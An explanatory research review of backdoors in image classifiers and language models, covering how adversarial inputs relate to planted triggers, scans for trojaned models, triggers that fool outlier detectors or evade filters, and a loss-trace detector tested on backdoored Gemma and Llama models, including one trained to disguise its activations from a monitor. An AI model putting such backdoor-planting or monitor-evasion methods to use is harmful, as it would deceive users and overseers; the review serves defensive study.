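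Triggers specific to each input weaken the boundary argument. If the attacker can compute a new pattern for every picture, each pattern only has to be strong enough for its own picture, not for the most difficult one, so a smaller change may be enough. STRIP fails on such triggers, but that may be because blending destroys the pattern, not because the triggered inputs lie close to the boundary. SCALE-UP's success suggests that at least some of these triggers are still robust to other disturbances.

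Triggers spread over the whole picture are hard for some tests to detect but not for others. The mutation test had its lowest AUROC for triggered inputs on the watermark, which Jin and colleagues attribute to the spread of the pattern. STRIP made no errors on a partly transparent cartoon figure that covered the entire CIFAR-10 picture. The figure was the same in every triggered input and evidently survived blending, which seems to affect STRIP's accuracy more than the trigger's size does.

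A small model may not have enough spare capacity for a robust backdoor. Jin and colleagues repeated their test with dropout, which switches off random neurons instead of adding noise to the weights. Dropout separated triggered from normal inputs on the traffic-sign and face models but not on the four-layer digit model. They explain that only a few neurons in the digit model carry the backdoor, so dropout disrupts it as easily as it disrupts normal classification. Gaussian noise did work on the digit model, so the result depends on the type of disturbance as well as the model's size.

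### New objects and honest mistakes

The boundary argument gives no firm basis for predicting how out-of-distribution inputs will behave, since nobody chose how far to move them. If the classifier scores "airplane" and "bird" about equally for a picture of a kite, the kite lies near a boundary and will probably look adversarial. If the kite's outline places it well inside the airplane class, it will look normal. It might even keep its label under the large noise and look triggered, if the outline is an unusually strong feature.

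Jin and colleagues ran only normal, adversarial and triggered inputs through their two stages, so they did not test out-of-distribution inputs. The closest evidence on those comes from Wang and colleagues, who measured the flip rates of ordinary test pictures that the classifier mislabelled without any attack. These rates averaged 15% on digits and 18% on CIFAR-10, against 1.3% and 2.2% for normal pictures. On CIFAR-10, the mislabelled pictures had a higher flip rate than inputs attacked with a single gradient step.

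Those pictures came from the same source as the training data, so they can't represent new kinds of object. But they show that a label can be fragile even without an attacker. When the first stage raises an alarm, an operator can infer that the model's answer is unreliable, but needs other evidence before blaming an attack.

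## How adversarial and out-of-distribution inputs behave inside a backdoored model

An attacker who adds computed noise to a cat photograph chooses whatever change raises the classifier's loss fastest. If the classifier contains a backdoor, that change may be one that activates it, even if the attacker doesn't know the backdoor exists. The photograph would then be made like an adversarial input but cause the wrong label through the same mechanism as a backdoor trigger. Three groups of researchers have looked for this effect, in three types of model, and their results differ.

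### Drift towards the target class

Mu, Niu and colleagues (2022), in *Progressive Backdoor Erasing via connecting Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, planted backdoors in ResNets at a poisoning rate of 10%. They then computed adversarial versions of 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures without aiming for a particular wrong label. On a clean network, the wrong labels were about equally common, or 11% for each of the nine wrong classes. On networks with a trigger that slightly warps the picture, more than 40% of the adversarial pictures were classified as the backdoor's target class, whichever of the ten classes that was. Other triggers and a dataset of traffic signs gave similar results. Xu, Ersoy and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Soldier*, also found that universal perturbations need a smaller change on backdoored models than on clean ones.

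Mu and colleagues infer that adversarial and triggered pictures activate the same neurons, based on the distance between their activations in the last convolutional layer. For the warping trigger, this distance was 48.1 when the adversarial pictures were computed on a clean network, but only 15.9 when they were computed on the backdoored network. For a trigger blended over the whole picture, it fell from 124.2 to 75.1.

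These distances are weaker evidence than the drift itself. In the last layers, an adversarial image that the model classifies as "airplane" will lie near triggered images with the same label, even if the backdoor played no part in the misclassification. Mu and colleagues also chose different attack settings for each backdoor, so other attacks may produce less drift. They speculate that the drift occurs because the search tends to activate neurons that respond to the trigger.

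They do prove a related result for linear classifiers whose trigger is a fixed pattern added to the picture. The result is a lower bound on the fraction of the adversarial change's length that lies along the trigger. In the most favourable case, the bound is 0.38. A random change to a CIFAR-10 picture would typically score below 0.02, so the adversarial change is related to the trigger, but a change that just meets the bound would still point mostly in other directions.

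### The backdoor direction in vision transformers

Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, compared the two kinds of input at every layer instead of only the last. A vision transformer cuts a picture into square patches and keeps a list of activations, called a token, for each patch. An extra token, the class token, gathers information from the others, which the model uses to make its prediction. The models had 12 layers and came from a public collection of backdoored classifiers.

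Write h_l(x) for the activations of picture x at layer l, and G(x) for the same picture with the trigger. The backdoor direction at that layer is the average change that the trigger causes:

r_l = average over x of [ h_l(G(x)) − h_l(x) ]

Suppose the trigger moves a cat's activations from (1, 2) to (5, 2.2) and a dog's from (0, 3) to (4, 2.8). The changes are (4, 0.2) and (4, −0.2), and their average, (4, 0), is the trigger's direction. Averaging cancels the effects specific to each picture and leaves the shift they share.

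The formula would produce a direction even if the model made no use of it, so Karayalçin and colleagues tested whether it controls the backdoor. Across 33 models with working backdoors, adding the direction to all the tokens of clean pictures sent 93.7% of them to the target class. Subtracting it from triggered pictures restored the original label for 53.8%. They then removed the direction from the weights. If r̂ is the direction scaled to length 1, each weight matrix W that writes to the tokens becomes

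W_new = W − r̂ r̂ᵀ W

This deletes the part of the layer's output that lies along r̂. With r̂ = (1, 0), an output of (3, 2) becomes (0, 2). The average attack success rate fell from 97.7% to 6.7%, and accuracy on clean pictures only from 82.8% to 82.0%. The exception was a blended trigger on CIFAR-100, which still worked about half the time in one model.

The appendix shows that in one CIFAR-100 model, the edit cut recall for what is evidently the target class from about 90% to 0, so the edited model no longer recognised any genuine pictures of that class. Overall accuracy barely changed because this was only one of 100 classes. In that model, at least, the direction contained ordinary evidence for the target class as well as the trigger.

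### Which triggers an adversarial search finds

Karayalçin and colleagues compared adversarial changes with this direction by running projected gradient descent with a limit of 8 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale. They used 5 steps on clean pictures and 15 on triggered ones. Yin and colleagues had earlier found that triggered pictures need many more steps before their labels change, as expected from the boundary argument.

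For each picture, they measured how the attack changed the class token and computed the cosine similarity between this change and the backdoor direction. A value of 1 means the two directions are the same, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means they are opposite. The table gives results for CIFAR-100 at a poisoning rate of 5%. Each similarity is an average over the clean pictures that the attack pushed to the target class, with the average for all other clean pictures in brackets.

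| Trigger | Clean pictures pushed to the target class | Similarity at layer 6 | Similarity at layer 11 | Triggered pictures pushed back to their original class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer colours (BPP) | 31% | 0.77 (0.32) | 0.87 (0.16) | 21% |
| Slight warping (WaNet) | 1.9% | 0.68 (−0.12) | 0.73 (−0.05) | 25% |
| Faint pattern specific to each picture (SSBA) | 0.03%, a single picture | 0.00 (−0.19) | 0.13 (−0.06) | 25% |
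| Visible patch (BadNets) | 5.5% | 0.03 (0.04) | 0.27 (0.02) | 32% |
| Blended picture | 0.2% | 0.08 (0.02) | 0.46 (0.00) | 22% |

If misclassified images were spread evenly, each class would receive about 1% of them. In the patch-trigger model, the target class receives well over 1% of the misclassified adversarial images, but their activations don't follow the backdoor direction in the middle layers. They move closer to it only near the final layers, as the activations of any image classified as the target class would. In the warping-trigger model, fewer adversarial images are classified as the target class, but the activations of those that are mostly follow the backdoor direction.

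The drift that Mu and colleagues measured can therefore occur without the shared mechanism they inferred from it. On CIFAR-10, the attack made a transformer with the warping backdoor assign 35% of clean pictures to the target class. At layer 8, the average similarity for these pictures was only 0.12, with a standard deviation of 0.44, so some seem to have activated the backdoor, but many did not.

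The size limit explains much of the difference between triggers. Turning a mid-grey pixel white takes a change of about 128, and the attack can only change it by 8, so it can't draw a white square. It can, however, imitate a trigger made of many tiny changes. The way the model detects each trigger across its layers also fits this explanation. The transformer can detect a subtle, spread-out trigger in each image patch separately, and the signal reaches the class token in the middle layers. A visible square has a fixed place, so the model needs to find particular features in particular positions. An attacker who changes all pixels slightly can add a little evidence for the subtle trigger everywhere, but this does little to imitate the visible square.

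Some subtle triggers are still hard to find. The faint picture-specific pattern attracted only one of 3,200 clean pictures on CIFAR-100. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, it attracted 70% of clean pictures at a poisoning rate of 10% but only 4% at a rate of 5%. The attacker can reach a subtle trigger, but whether the search finds it also depends on the dataset and how the model learned the trigger.

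When the search starts from triggered pictures, it runs in the opposite direction and largely undoes the backdoor. In the last layers, the similarity was strongly negative for all the triggers in the table, usually even when the picture ended up in some third class. On CIFAR-10 at the same poisoning rate, for four of the six triggers, more than 60% of triggered pictures got their original label back. (For a sixth trigger on CIFAR-100, a patch optimised against the model, the reported share is 46%, but the counts in the appendix imply 6%.) The model can therefore label a picture of a dog with a white square and computed noise as "dog", and someone who checks only the label would miss both manipulations.

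### An image-text model with separate clusters

*InverTune* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied CLIP, a model that turns pictures and captions into vectors in the same space and labels a picture with the caption whose vector is most similar. They planted a backdoor that made triggered pictures match captions about mushrooms. The triggered pictures formed a separate cluster from pictures of real mushrooms. Adversarial pictures were far from the triggered ones, but most matched the mushroom caption better than their original caption.

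Two pictures can match the same caption without resembling each other. Suppose the caption's vector is (1, 0) and the pictures' vectors are (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8). Each picture has a similarity of 0.6 with the caption, but their similarity with each other is 0.36 − 0.64 = −0.28. This would be less likely in an ordinary classifier, where each class forms a single cluster. CLIP learned from captions rather than a fixed list of classes, which probably explains part of the disagreement with Mu and colleagues.

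Sun and colleagues added a universal perturbation to clean pictures and recorded which of 1,000 labels became more common. "Mushroom" rose by 97 percentage points under a backdoor designed for CLIP, and by between 4 and 61 points under five others. With the warping trigger, "mushroom" rose by 26.4 points and "agaric", a kind of mushroom, by 26.0. A defender can therefore identify the target class, or a class close to it, without knowing the trigger.

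When Sun and colleagues tuned the CLIP model using the universal perturbation, the backdoor remained, and triggered pictures still got the target label 53% of the time on average. When they instead reconstructed a working trigger and tuned the model with that, the average fell to 0.13%. Mu and colleagues had more success with adversarial pictures. They fine-tuned on them with the correct labels, then on clean pictures, and the attack success rate on CIFAR-10 fell below 1.5% for all five backdoors. But fine-tuning on clean pictures alone reduced it to between 4% and 13%. The adversarial pictures mattered more on Tiny-ImageNet, where they cut the success rate of a patch trigger from 99% to 2%. The two repair methods differ in other ways, so the comparison only suggests that adversarial inputs are a better stand-in for triggers in convolutional classifiers than in CLIP.

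| | Mu and colleagues | Karayalçin and colleagues | Sun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Convolutional classifiers | Vision transformers | CLIP, mainly with a convolutional image encoder |
| Adversarial attack | Separate change for each picture, settings chosen per backdoor | Separate change for each picture, same limit throughout | AdvCLIP, an attack made for such models, and universal perturbations |
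| What they compared | Activations in the last convolutional layer | Direction of change at every layer | Final picture vectors and their match with captions |
| Drift to the target class | Strong | Strong for some triggers and datasets | Weak to very strong |
| Same mechanism as the trigger | Inferred from distance | Yes for some subtle triggers, no for patches | No, judging by distance |

Only the middle study followed the computation from layer to layer, so it is the strongest evidence about mechanism. It also offers a way to reconcile the other two. A backdoor makes its target class easier to reach in general, and an adversarial search exploits that. Whether the inputs it finds also activate the computation that recognises the trigger depends on whether changes of the permitted size can imitate the trigger.

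### Unfamiliar pictures as probes

A backdoor can also alter how a classifier treats out-of-distribution inputs. Mirzaei, Ansari and colleagues (2025), in *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples*, use this to check whether a model contains a backdoor at all. They argue that learning a trigger distorts the decision boundary and leaves "blind spots", regions of unfamiliar inputs that the classifier takes for familiar ones. When they added known triggers to pictures of pure noise, backdoored classifiers became much more confident than clean ones. The scan, called TRODO, doesn't need the trigger:

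1. Distort some photographs so heavily that they no longer belong to any class.
2. Record the classifier's highest class probability for each of them.
3. Use projected gradient descent to raise this probability with a small change to the picture.
4. Average the increase over all the pictures, and report a backdoor if it is much larger than for a clean reference model.

The permitted change is the smallest one that brings the reference model's average confidence to 0.5. In an invented example with ten classes, this change might raise a clean classifier's average confidence from 0.1 to 0.5 and a backdoored one's from 0.1 to 0.9. The average increases to compare are then 0.4 and 0.8.

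In a collection where half the models had backdoors, the scan correctly classified 90.7% of models when the backdoor had a single target class. Without any of the original training data, it correctly classified 79.4%. On TrojAI, a harder public benchmark, accuracy ranged from 61% to 86%. The probes work best when they resemble the training data. For CIFAR-10 classifiers, accuracy was 96.8% with similar photographs and 78.7% with pictures of clothing. Attackers who trained their models to hide the effect lowered average accuracy from 87.5% to 75.9% in the hardest case, where every class had its own target.

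Each altered probe is out-of-distribution and adversarial. Mirzaei and colleagues hope that the change also imitates the trigger, but the scan doesn't depend on this. They prove, for linear and simplified two-layer networks, that sensitivity to small changes grows at least in proportion to the share of poisoned data and the size of the trigger. This sensitivity could increase in many directions, including ones unrelated to the trigger. A positive scan is therefore evidence about the model but doesn't show how any single input works.

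### Backdoors in the out-of-distribution detector

An attacker can also use the backdoor to fool the out-of-distribution detector. Many systems treat an input as out-of-distribution when the classifier's highest class probability is low. In *Backdooring Outlier Detection Methods*, Taghavi and Mirzaei (2024) plant two types of trigger that manipulate this probability. An in-trigger raises it for an out-of-distribution picture, so the classifier confidently labels a kite "airplane". An out-trigger lowers it for an in-distribution picture, so the detector rejects a dog even though the classifier still labels it "dog".

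They compute both types of trigger on a substitute classifier trained on a tenth of the data. They plant the in-triggers by adding them to heavily distorted photographs and labelling these as normal classes. An out-trigger has to lower the model's confidence, but repeatedly showing the model a pattern with one label raises it. They therefore put the same picture into the training set once for each class, with a different label each time. The model lowers its loss by spreading its probability over all the classes when the pattern is present.

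On street scenes, the detector's AUROC was 0.84 without triggers. With in-triggers on all unfamiliar pictures and out-triggers on all familiar ones, it fell to 0.02, so the ranking was almost perfectly reversed. Nine older backdoor attacks only lowered the AUROC to between 0.44 and 0.60, roughly as one would expect from a trigger that makes the classifier more confident about both familiar and unfamiliar pictures. Seven backdoor defences left the detector's AUROC under the new attack at 0.16 or lower.

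Taghavi and Mirzaei built their triggers as adversarial perturbations against the substitute classifier. Such perturbations often transfer to other models, so part of the attack might also work on a clean model. The out-trigger misleads diagnosis the most, because it makes a familiar input, such as a picture of a dog, set off the alarm for unfamiliar inputs. An operator who sees that alarm will collect more pictures of dogs, although the model already knows dogs and the fault is in its weights.

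### Triggers that the model never saw in training

A filter that blocks one known trigger works only if the attacker keeps using that trigger. In *Lilith*, Feng, Su and colleagues (2026) poison the training data with a single trigger, the anchor, then attack the finished model with a family of other triggers that were absent from training. They can't see the victim's model, so they choose the family using a substitute model. They report high success rates for the family, only slightly below the anchor's, across several datasets and types of network.

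Their explanation depends on activations, not on how similar the triggers look. The anchor should bring all triggered pictures into a compact region well inside the target class, and a variant works if it brings pictures into the same region. Let γ be the margin by which the target class leads at the centre of that region. Let L be the most that any class score can change per unit of distance. Let ρ be the distance from this centre to the variant's own centre, plus the radius that holds nearly all pictures with the variant. The variant is certain to work for these pictures if

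2Lρ < γ

The factor of 2 is there because the target's score may fall by Lρ while a rival's rises by the same amount. Suppose L = 1 and γ = 6. A variant with radius 1 whose centre is 1.5 away has ρ = 2.5, so 2Lρ is 5, which is less than γ, and the guarantee holds. If its centre is 2.5 away, 2Lρ is 7 and the guarantee no longer holds, although the variant may still work.

An attacker can check this only on the substitute, so Feng and colleagues have to assume that the victim's activations are arranged similarly. If they are, a defender who reconstructs the anchor and filters it out of incoming pictures would leave the other variants working. Defences that alter the shared region of activations have a better chance, because all the variants depend on it.

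### Inputs that belong to two kinds

In a backdoored model, the origin of an input and its mechanism can put it in different categories:

| Input | Did someone search for the change? | Unfamiliar source? | Does it use the backdoor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat with noise that follows the backdoor direction | Yes, for this picture | No | Yes |
| Cat with noise that would also fool a clean model | Yes, for this picture | No | Probably not |
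| Dog with a variant of the planted trigger | Yes, once for all pictures | No | Yes |
| Kite with an in-trigger | Yes, once for all pictures | Yes | Yes |
| Distorted photograph altered during a scan | Yes, for this picture | Yes | Possibly |

The definition of an adversarial input refers to an unmodified model, so a developer can tell the first two rows apart by testing the noise on a clean copy of the classifier. Noise that fools both models exploits a weakness that predates the backdoor. If it fools only the backdoored model, the search has found a substitute for the trigger, and the developer needs to repair the weights. The experiments on CLIP suggest that adversarial training might be enough or might miss the weakness.

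Without a clean copy of the model, a researcher who knows the trigger could remove the backdoor direction from the weights and run the noisy cat image again. If the prediction changes from "airplane" back to "cat", the noise relied on that direction. The researcher would also have to test the edited model on real airplanes. If it no longer recognises them, as happened with one target class on CIFAR-100, the noisy cat would have lost the "airplane" label however the noise worked.

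The overlap also complicates experiments that measure how well a detector separates the kinds of input. Researchers often plant a backdoor in a model and then compute the adversarial inputs on that same model. The adversarial and triggered inputs will mostly work through different mechanisms if the trigger is a visible patch, but if the trigger is subtle, some of the adversarial inputs may work through the backdoor. A detector that groups those inputs with the triggered ones would be marked wrong, even though they share a mechanism.

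## Comparing how inputs respond to small changes in the weights

Suppose a backdoored classifier labels two pictures "airplane", one because it shows wings and the other because it contains a white square. Changing the weights to weaken the response to wings should raise the loss on the first picture and leave the loss on the second about the same. Functional attribution, the method of Keenan and colleagues, relies on this difference. It makes many small changes to the weights, records how the loss on each input changes, and flags inputs whose losses don't rise and fall with those of trusted inputs. It doesn't use activations, so an attacker who has made them look normal won't necessarily evade detection.

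### Influence functions

Statisticians have used influence functions since the 1970s to estimate how a fitted model would change if one data point counted for more or less. For a neural network, the question is how giving training example i slightly more weight would change the loss on another input j. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, start from the classical formula:

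influence of i on j = −gⱼᵀ H⁻¹ gᵢ

Here gᵢ and gⱼ are the gradients of the two losses with respect to the weights. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the total training loss. It describes how steeply that loss curves upwards around the trained weights. Suppose the model has a single weight, the curvature is 10, and the gradients are 2 for example i and 3 for input j. Counting example i 10% more moves the weight by −0.1 × 2/10 = −0.02, which changes the loss on j by 3 × −0.02 = −0.06.

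The formula breaks down for neural networks. Their weights can change in many ways without affecting the total loss, so some curvatures are zero and H has no inverse. For large models, H is also too big to compute. Kreer and colleagues therefore replace the single set of trained weights with a probability distribution over weights, in which a lower loss makes weights more likely. The influence then becomes a covariance:

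influence of i on j = −Cov(ℓᵢ, ℓⱼ) = −(E[ℓᵢℓⱼ] − E[ℓᵢ]E[ℓⱼ])

The probability of weights θ is proportional to exp(−β₁ℓ₁(θ) − β₂ℓ₂(θ) − …), where ℓᵢ is the loss on example i and βᵢ is the importance of that example. Raising βᵢ makes weights with a high loss on i less likely. If those weights also have a high loss on j, the average loss on j falls. Differentiating that average with respect to βᵢ gives the covariance of the two losses exactly, without computing a Hessian.

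Kreer and colleagues tested these influence estimates by retraining CIFAR-10 classifiers on random subsets of the data and checking how well the estimates predicted the new losses. The estimates did about as well as the leading approximation of the classical formula. They did worse on a small language model, which Kreer and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of sampling its weights.

The covariance is also meaningful for inputs outside the training set. *The Loss Kernel* (Adam, 2025) uses it as a general measure of how similarly a trained network treats two inputs. Keenan and colleagues cite evidence that this measure captures more than surface resemblance. In a transformer trained on two kinds of modular arithmetic, for example, the influences reflected which of two internal circuits the network used for an input.

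### The detector step by step

Ordinary influence functions need the training data and the correct labels, and an operator who has downloaded a finished model has neither. Keenan and colleagues compare each new input with a trusted set instead, and they measure its loss against the label that the model itself predicted. For the dog with the white square, the loss shows how firmly an altered copy of the model still answers "airplane". The detector works like this:

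1. Split the trusted inputs into a sampling set, which guides the changes to the weights, and a reference set, which serves for comparison.
2. Run the unaltered model on every reference and test input and record its predicted labels.
3. Starting from the trained weights, take a small random step that keeps the loss on the sampling set low.
4. Compute the loss of every reference and test input against its recorded label.
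5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times. The list of an input's losses is its loss trace.
6. Discard the beginning of each trace, then correlate each test input's trace with the trace of every reference input.
7. Combine these correlations into one score. A low score counts as abnormal.

The steps in the weights come from stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, a standard way of sampling from a distribution like the one above:

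θ_next = θ − (ε/2) [ b ∇L(θ) + c (θ − θ\*) ] + noise

L is the total loss on the sampling set, estimated from a random batch. θ\* is the trained weights, and ε is both the step size and the variance of the noise. The term with b steers the sampler away from weights that spoil normal predictions. The term with c pulls the weights back towards θ\*, so the sampler explores only models close to the trained one.

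Real traces have hundreds of entries, but four invented ones are enough to show the comparison:

| Input | Loss trace | Correlation with the trusted airplane |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted airplane | 0.1, 0.3, 0.2, 0.4 | |
| Clean airplane | 0.2, 0.5, 0.4, 0.7 | 0.99 |
| Dog with a white square | 0.1, 0.2, 0.9, 0.4 | 0.07 |

The simplest way to combine the correlations is to average them over the whole reference set. For image classifiers, Keenan and colleagues also average within each class and keep the highest class average. Suppose a clean airplane image correlates at 0.6 with trusted airplane images and at 0.1 with each of the other nine classes, while a triggered image correlates at 0.1 with all ten. The overall averages are 0.15 and 0.1, which are hard to tell apart, but the highest class averages are 0.6 and 0.1.

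A third version replaces ordinary correlation with the concordance correlation coefficient, which also falls when two traces differ in average or in spread:

concordance = 2σ₁₂ / [σ₁² + σ₂² + (μ₁ − μ₂)²]

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the averages of the two traces, σ₁² and σ₂² are their variances, and σ₁₂ is their covariance. If two traces have the same average and one always deviates from it twice as far as the other, in the same direction, their correlation is 1 and their concordance is 0.8.

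### Why a backdoor's losses should move separately

The covariance of two traces has a simple approximation. Write Δ for the difference between the sampled weights and the trained ones, and let H now be the curvature of the loss on trusted inputs. If the trained weights are at a minimum of that loss, it rises by about ½ΔᵀHΔ. The sampler therefore visits Δ with a probability proportional to

exp(−½ Δᵀ (bH + cI) Δ)

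where I is the identity matrix. This is a bell curve centred on the trained weights with covariance matrix (bH + cI)⁻¹. For small changes, an input's loss moves by gᵀΔ, where g is its gradient. For two inputs with gradients g and g′,

Cov(ℓ, ℓ′) ≈ gᵀ E[ΔΔᵀ] g′ = gᵀ (bH + cI)⁻¹ g′

Apart from the sign, this is the classical influence with cI added, which makes the matrix invertible. After rotating the axes to line up with the curvature, it becomes a sum over directions:

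Cov(ℓ, ℓ′) ≈ Σₖ gₖ g′ₖ / (bλₖ + c)

where λₖ is the curvature in direction k. Directions of high curvature count for little, because the sampler can hardly move along them without raising the trusted loss. Flat directions, where the curvature is near zero, count the most.

The argument about backdoors starts from the attacker's need to keep the model accurate on clean inputs. Moving the weights by 0.1 in a direction with curvature 100 raises the loss on trusted inputs by ½ × 100 × 0.01 = 0.5, while the same move in a flat direction does not raise it. A backdoor that depended on high-curvature directions would damage normal predictions, and ordinary testing would probably expose it. The weight changes that implement a backdoor should therefore lie mostly in flat directions. If the gradients of triggered inputs also lie in flat directions, and those of trusted inputs lie in high-curvature directions,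 the two sets of gradients share no direction and their covariance is zero.

The last claim doesn't follow directly from the one before it. The gradient of a triggered input covers every weight that affects the output, including weights in early layers that also process ordinary pictures, so it may not lie in the same directions as the attacker's changes. Measurements are needed to check whether it does. Flatness also depends on the trusted set. If the model recognises a rare breed of dog by specialised features, and no trusted picture shows that breed, those features can also lie in flat directions. An alarm would then indicate a mechanism that the trusted set doesn't cover, whether or not an attacker planted it.

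### A case that works and a case that fails

Suppose a model has three weights with curvatures 100, 0 and 0, and b and c are both 1. The three directions then count for 1/101, 1 and 1. The trusted airplane's gradient is (1, 0.1, 0).

| Input | Gradient | Variance of its loss | Covariance with trusted airplane | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean airplane | (0.9, 0.1, 0.02) | 0.0184 | 0.0189 | 0.99 |
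| Triggered input, backdoor A | (0.1, 0, 1) | 1.0001 | 0.0010 | 0.01 |
| Triggered input, backdoor B | (0.1, 1, 0) | 1.0001 | 0.1010 | 0.72 |

For the clean airplane, the covariance is 1 × 0.9/101 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0189. Dividing this by the square root of the product of the two variances, 0.0199 for the trusted airplane and 0.0184 for the clean one, gives a correlation of 0.99. Backdoor A uses a flat direction that the trusted airplane doesn't, so the detector easily separates it.

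Backdoor B uses a flat direction in weight space on which the trusted airplane also depends slightly. The trusted gradient is only a tenth as large there as in its main direction, but the sampler moves about ten times as far, so that small component accounts for half the variance of the trusted loss. Weighting by curvature raises the similarity between the two gradients from 0.20 to a correlation of 0.72, so an operator who flags everything below 0.5 would miss the attack. Raw covariance is even more misleading because backdoor B scores five times as high as the clean airplane, which is why Keenan and colleagues use correlation by default.

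A stronger pull towards the trained weights would help here. With c = 100, the directions count for 1/200, 1/100 and 1/100, and the correlation for backdoor B falls to 0.21 while the clean airplane stays above 0.99. In tests on one CIFAR-10 backdoor, all versions of the detector worked well once c was above 1,000. This is consistent with the example, but the tests don't show that the detector worked well for the same reason.

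### The small-network check

Keenan and colleagues checked these assumptions on a network of about 12,500 weights, small enough that they could compute the full Hessian. They trained it on shrunken pictures of handwritten digits and planted a backdoor by blending a noise pattern into 2% of the training pictures. The network classified 93.5% of clean pictures correctly, and the backdoor succeeded 97.6% of the time.

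They then sorted the directions by curvature, steepest first. On average, the first 208 directions contained 90% of the energy (squared length) of clean inputs' gradients, while the same share for triggered inputs was spread over the first 1,605. The weight changes from planting the backdoor also lay mainly in flatter directions. Clean gradients tended to point the same way as trusted gradients along each direction, especially the steep ones. This tendency was weaker for triggered gradients.

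The separation is far from complete, since the 1,605 directions are only the steepest eighth. Keenan and colleagues show that detection can succeed despite this overlap if R² × A > 1. R is the overlap between trusted and clean gradients divided by the overlap between trusted and triggered gradients. A is the variance of triggered losses relative to that of clean losses, adjusted for the lengths of the gradients. The measured value of R² × A was 1.15. This is the square of the ratio of the clean correlation to the triggered one, which would make the clean correlation only about 7% higher. But the condition assumes the best case for the attacker, in which all the gradients point the same way along each direction, so the real difference was probably larger.

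The experiment's design may also favour the theory, because planting a backdoor in a network that has already learned the digits encourages weight changes that don't affect how it classifies them. A network trained on clean and poisoned pictures together could mix the two mechanisms more.

Keenan and colleagues warn that the bell-curve approximation isn't strictly valid for real networks, whose Hessians have no inverse even at the trained weights, and they offer the derivation as geometric intuition. The detector doesn't need the approximation because it estimates covariances by sampling. But the sampler must explore the distribution properly, and Kreer and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can guarantee this for deep networks. They also have no rigorous way to choose b and c, which determine what the method measures.

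### Backdoors in image classifiers

The main test used backdoored classifiers from *BackdoorBench* (2024), a public benchmark that compares attacks and defences. Some of its defences repair the model while others reject suspicious inputs, so the comparison needs a common measure. *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2023) introduced one, the Defense Effectiveness Rating (DER):

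DER = [ max(0, fall in attack success rate) − max(0, fall in clean accuracy) + 1 ] / 2

If a defence cuts the attack success rate from 95% to 5% and clean accuracy from 93% to 88%, its rating is (0.90 − 0.05 + 1)/2 = 0.925. A perfect defence against an attack that would otherwise always succeed scores 1. A defence that does nothing scores 0.5 rather than 0, so a rating near 0.5 indicates little or no net benefit.

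When scoring detectors, Keenan and colleagues counted a rejected clean picture as an error and a rejected triggered picture as a failed attack. The table gives average ratings at a poisoning rate of 5%, with each input judged on its own. Among the competing defences, ANP prunes neurons, NC reconstructs the trigger, and STRIP is the blending test described earlier.

| Training data | Best competing defence | Average correlation | Best-class correlation | Best-class concordance |
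|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.931 (ANP) | 0.930 | 0.963 | 0.938 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.878 (NC) | 0.862 | 0.940 | 0.919 |
| Traffic signs | 0.896 (ANP) | 0.976 | 0.899 | 0.939 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.863 (STRIP) | 0.784 | 0.831 | 0.914 |
| All 25 combinations of attack and dataset | 0.833 (STRIP) | 0.890 | 0.910 | 0.928 |

The concordance version of functional attribution beat STRIP, the strongest competitor overall, by 0.095 (p = 0.026). It was also more consistent than the older defences. ABL, for example, which tries to train a clean model on poisoned data, ranged from 0.12 to 0.92 on CIFAR-10 alone. But functional attribution did poorly on Tiny-ImageNet against BPP, a trigger that reduces the number of colours. Two of its three versions scored 0.50, the same as no defence. The concordance version scored 0.77, and the best competitor scored 0.999.

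These ratings are higher than an operator should expect. Keenan and colleagues chose the threshold that gave each detector its best rating on each attack, a choice that requires knowing which inputs are triggered. The repair methods didn't have this advantage, because their ratings come from published results with default settings. The concordance version is also the best of three that Keenan and colleagues compared on the same attacks, though no version was best on every dataset.

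The 25 combinations leave out BadNets, the white-square attack, because Keenan and colleagues couldn't reproduce its published success rates. *BackdoorBench* reports that most defences do well against BadNets, so including it might have narrowed the gap. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the best version of functional attribution averaged only 0.63 and the strongest competitor 0.59. The measure may account for part of that decline, because a defence can score at most 0.65 against an attack that succeeds only 30% of the time.

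### Backdoors in language models

For language models, the loss trace records the average loss on the model's own output. Keenan and colleagues planted backdoors by fine-tuning Gemma 2-2B and Llama 3.1 8B. The simple backdoor made the model answer with a fixed hostile sentence whenever the prompt contained a certain marker. A harder one did so when a short biography in the prompt described the user as a software engineer. For a third backdoor, they trained the model to make its activations on triggered prompts look normal.

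Each row of the table compares functional attribution, using the average correlation, with the best of four activation-based detectors for that row. The four detectors are two versions of the Mahalanobis detector, a detector that tracks an input's neighbours from layer to layer, and a detector that tries to reconstruct the activations.

| Backdoor | Model | Fine-tuning examples | Best activation-based AUROC | Functional attribution AUROC |
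|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marker | Gemma | 1,024 | 0.834 | 0.999 |
| Marker | Gemma | 4,096 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Marker | Llama | 1,024 | 0.825 | 0.987 |
| Marker | Llama | 4,096 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| User's profession | Gemma | 16,384 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Disguised activations | Gemma | 16,384 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

The disguise lowered the ordinary Mahalanobis detector's AUROC to 0.660 and didn't affect functional attribution, but the training targeted a Mahalanobis detector. In a summary for general readers, Keenan and colleagues describe their approach as free of assumptions that attackers can exploit. That goes further than their experiments show, because they didn't test a model trained to make the losses on triggered inputs rise and fall with those on trusted inputs.

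The outputs also made detection easier. Every triggered prompt led to the same short hostile sentence, while clean prompts received ordinary answers, so a simple search for that sentence would have found every successful attack. Two traces can also move differently just because they measure the loss on different text. The test excluded triggered prompts that failed to activate the backdoor.

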